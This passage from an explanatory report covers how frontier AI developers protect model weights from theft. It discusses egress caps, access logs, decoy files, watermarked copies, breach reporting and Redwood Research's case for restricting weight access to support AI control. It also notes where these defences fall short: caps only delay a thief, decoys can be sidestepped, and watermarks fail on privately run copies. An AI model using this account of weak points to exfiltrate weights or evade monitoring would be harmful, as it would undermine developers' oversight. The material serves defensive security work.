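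The company could put both clusters behind the same cap or give the test cluster its own. Separate caps add up, so ten clusters capped at 1 MB a second each can send out 10 MB a second in total. A thief who reached all ten could copy a different piece of the model from each and have all of it in 28 hours. A test cluster is easier to cap tightly than a public service. A public service that sends a billion 500-word answers a day has to let out about 3 TB daily, three times the size of the model, while testers mostly need answers and scores.

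A cap on network transfer speed only delays a theft. Intruders downloaded Uber's files for about a month in 2016 without the company noticing. At 1 MB a second, a month is long enough to copy a 1 TB model more than twice. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, as Perceptics' staff did with travellers' photos. RAND therefore recommends blocking USB ports and banning personal devices near the weights.

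RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some called them an extremely useful way to prevent theft, while others thought they would seriously hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves. RAND says the limits might also stop working if much smaller models gained the same dangerous capabilities as large ones.

### Logs, decoys and marked copies

To notice a theft, a developer needs a record of who opened the weights. RAND asks for this at its lowest level of security, and at the second level it wants the record kept where nobody can edit it. Microsoft had no logs that could show how its signing key got out. In the example of the forgotten file, the central log would show the engineer's approved copy on Monday, but not someone reading that copy on Tuesday unless the debugging server kept its own log and sent it elsewhere. OpenAI says it has several ways of detecting theft but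 withholds the details.

A developer can also test its defences by attacking them. RAND recommends placing a program inside the protected area and having it continually try to copy itself to an outside address. Running the same test from the evaluation and debugging machines would show whether the egress limit covers them.

A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens it. Research storage would be a natural place for a decoy, since a thief would look for a folder of checkpoints. A file of the right size filled with random numbers would be enough, because the alert would go off before the thief could test them.

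A thief who knows where the real file is has no need to open a decoy, and an automatic job that reads every file in a folder will set off false alarms. RAND calls decoys controversial and says many experts believe they are ineffective. As far as the published accounts show, no decoy has revealed any of the known leaks of model weights.

A developer can make leaked copies traceable by making tiny changes to the weights, different in each copy, and recording who received which version. If a file appears online, the developer can compare it with the record to find whose copy it was. The changes have to survive compression, because rounding each weight to four bits would erase a change hidden in its last digits.

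There is little evidence that watermarking works on weights. Mistral's leaked model, miqu, carried a watermark, but users who tested it suspected Mistral anyway, so it is unclear how much the watermark helped. A mark in the files doesn't help if the thief runs the model privately and the developer never sees the files. Evaluation copies are also awkward to mark individually. If 100 jobs a day load the same file, the mark identifies the file but not the job it was stolen from.

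The EU code requires signatories to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. The code lists stolen weights as an example, so the rule covers a case that the law on personal data does not. The report goes to the regulator, not to the public.

### Do these controls slow research?

The main objection is that research depends on letting people try things quickly. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and harm US competitiveness.

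A developer could limit copies by keeping the weights from most researchers, who arguably don't need them. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that 90 per cent of the researchers at frontier developers who do fine-tuning run their scripts on machines that can read the weights. It argues that they could use something like Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models. With Tinker, the researcher writes the training method and sends the examples. The server runs the model and adjusts a small add-on file, so the researcher never handles the main weights.

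Redwood Research thinks most research at frontier developers could be done this way, or on small models and early checkpoints. The main exception is the study of a model's internal workings, and research on compressing models may be another. Redwood argues that even if 10 per cent of researchers still needed direct access, the developer could watch them more closely.

The 90 per cent figure is what the post calls an "informed" guess, and nobody has measured how much time such a switch would add or save. The approach may also use computing power less efficiently, according to the post. Thinking Machines, the company that makes Tinker, gave Redwood Research early access in return for bug reports. Still, Tinker does let researchers do varied fine-tuning without holding the model.

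Some ways of reducing copies also save time, which is why ByteDance and the Shanghai laboratory adopted them. The objection that limiting copies slows work is stronger for debugging, where an engineer may have to wait for approval or for signed code while a fault holds up everyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge exceptions to their controls, but neither has said whether any exception covers a machine that holds weights. A developer could limit such exceptions by recording each one in the registry of copies, with the machine's name and a date for deleting the copy.
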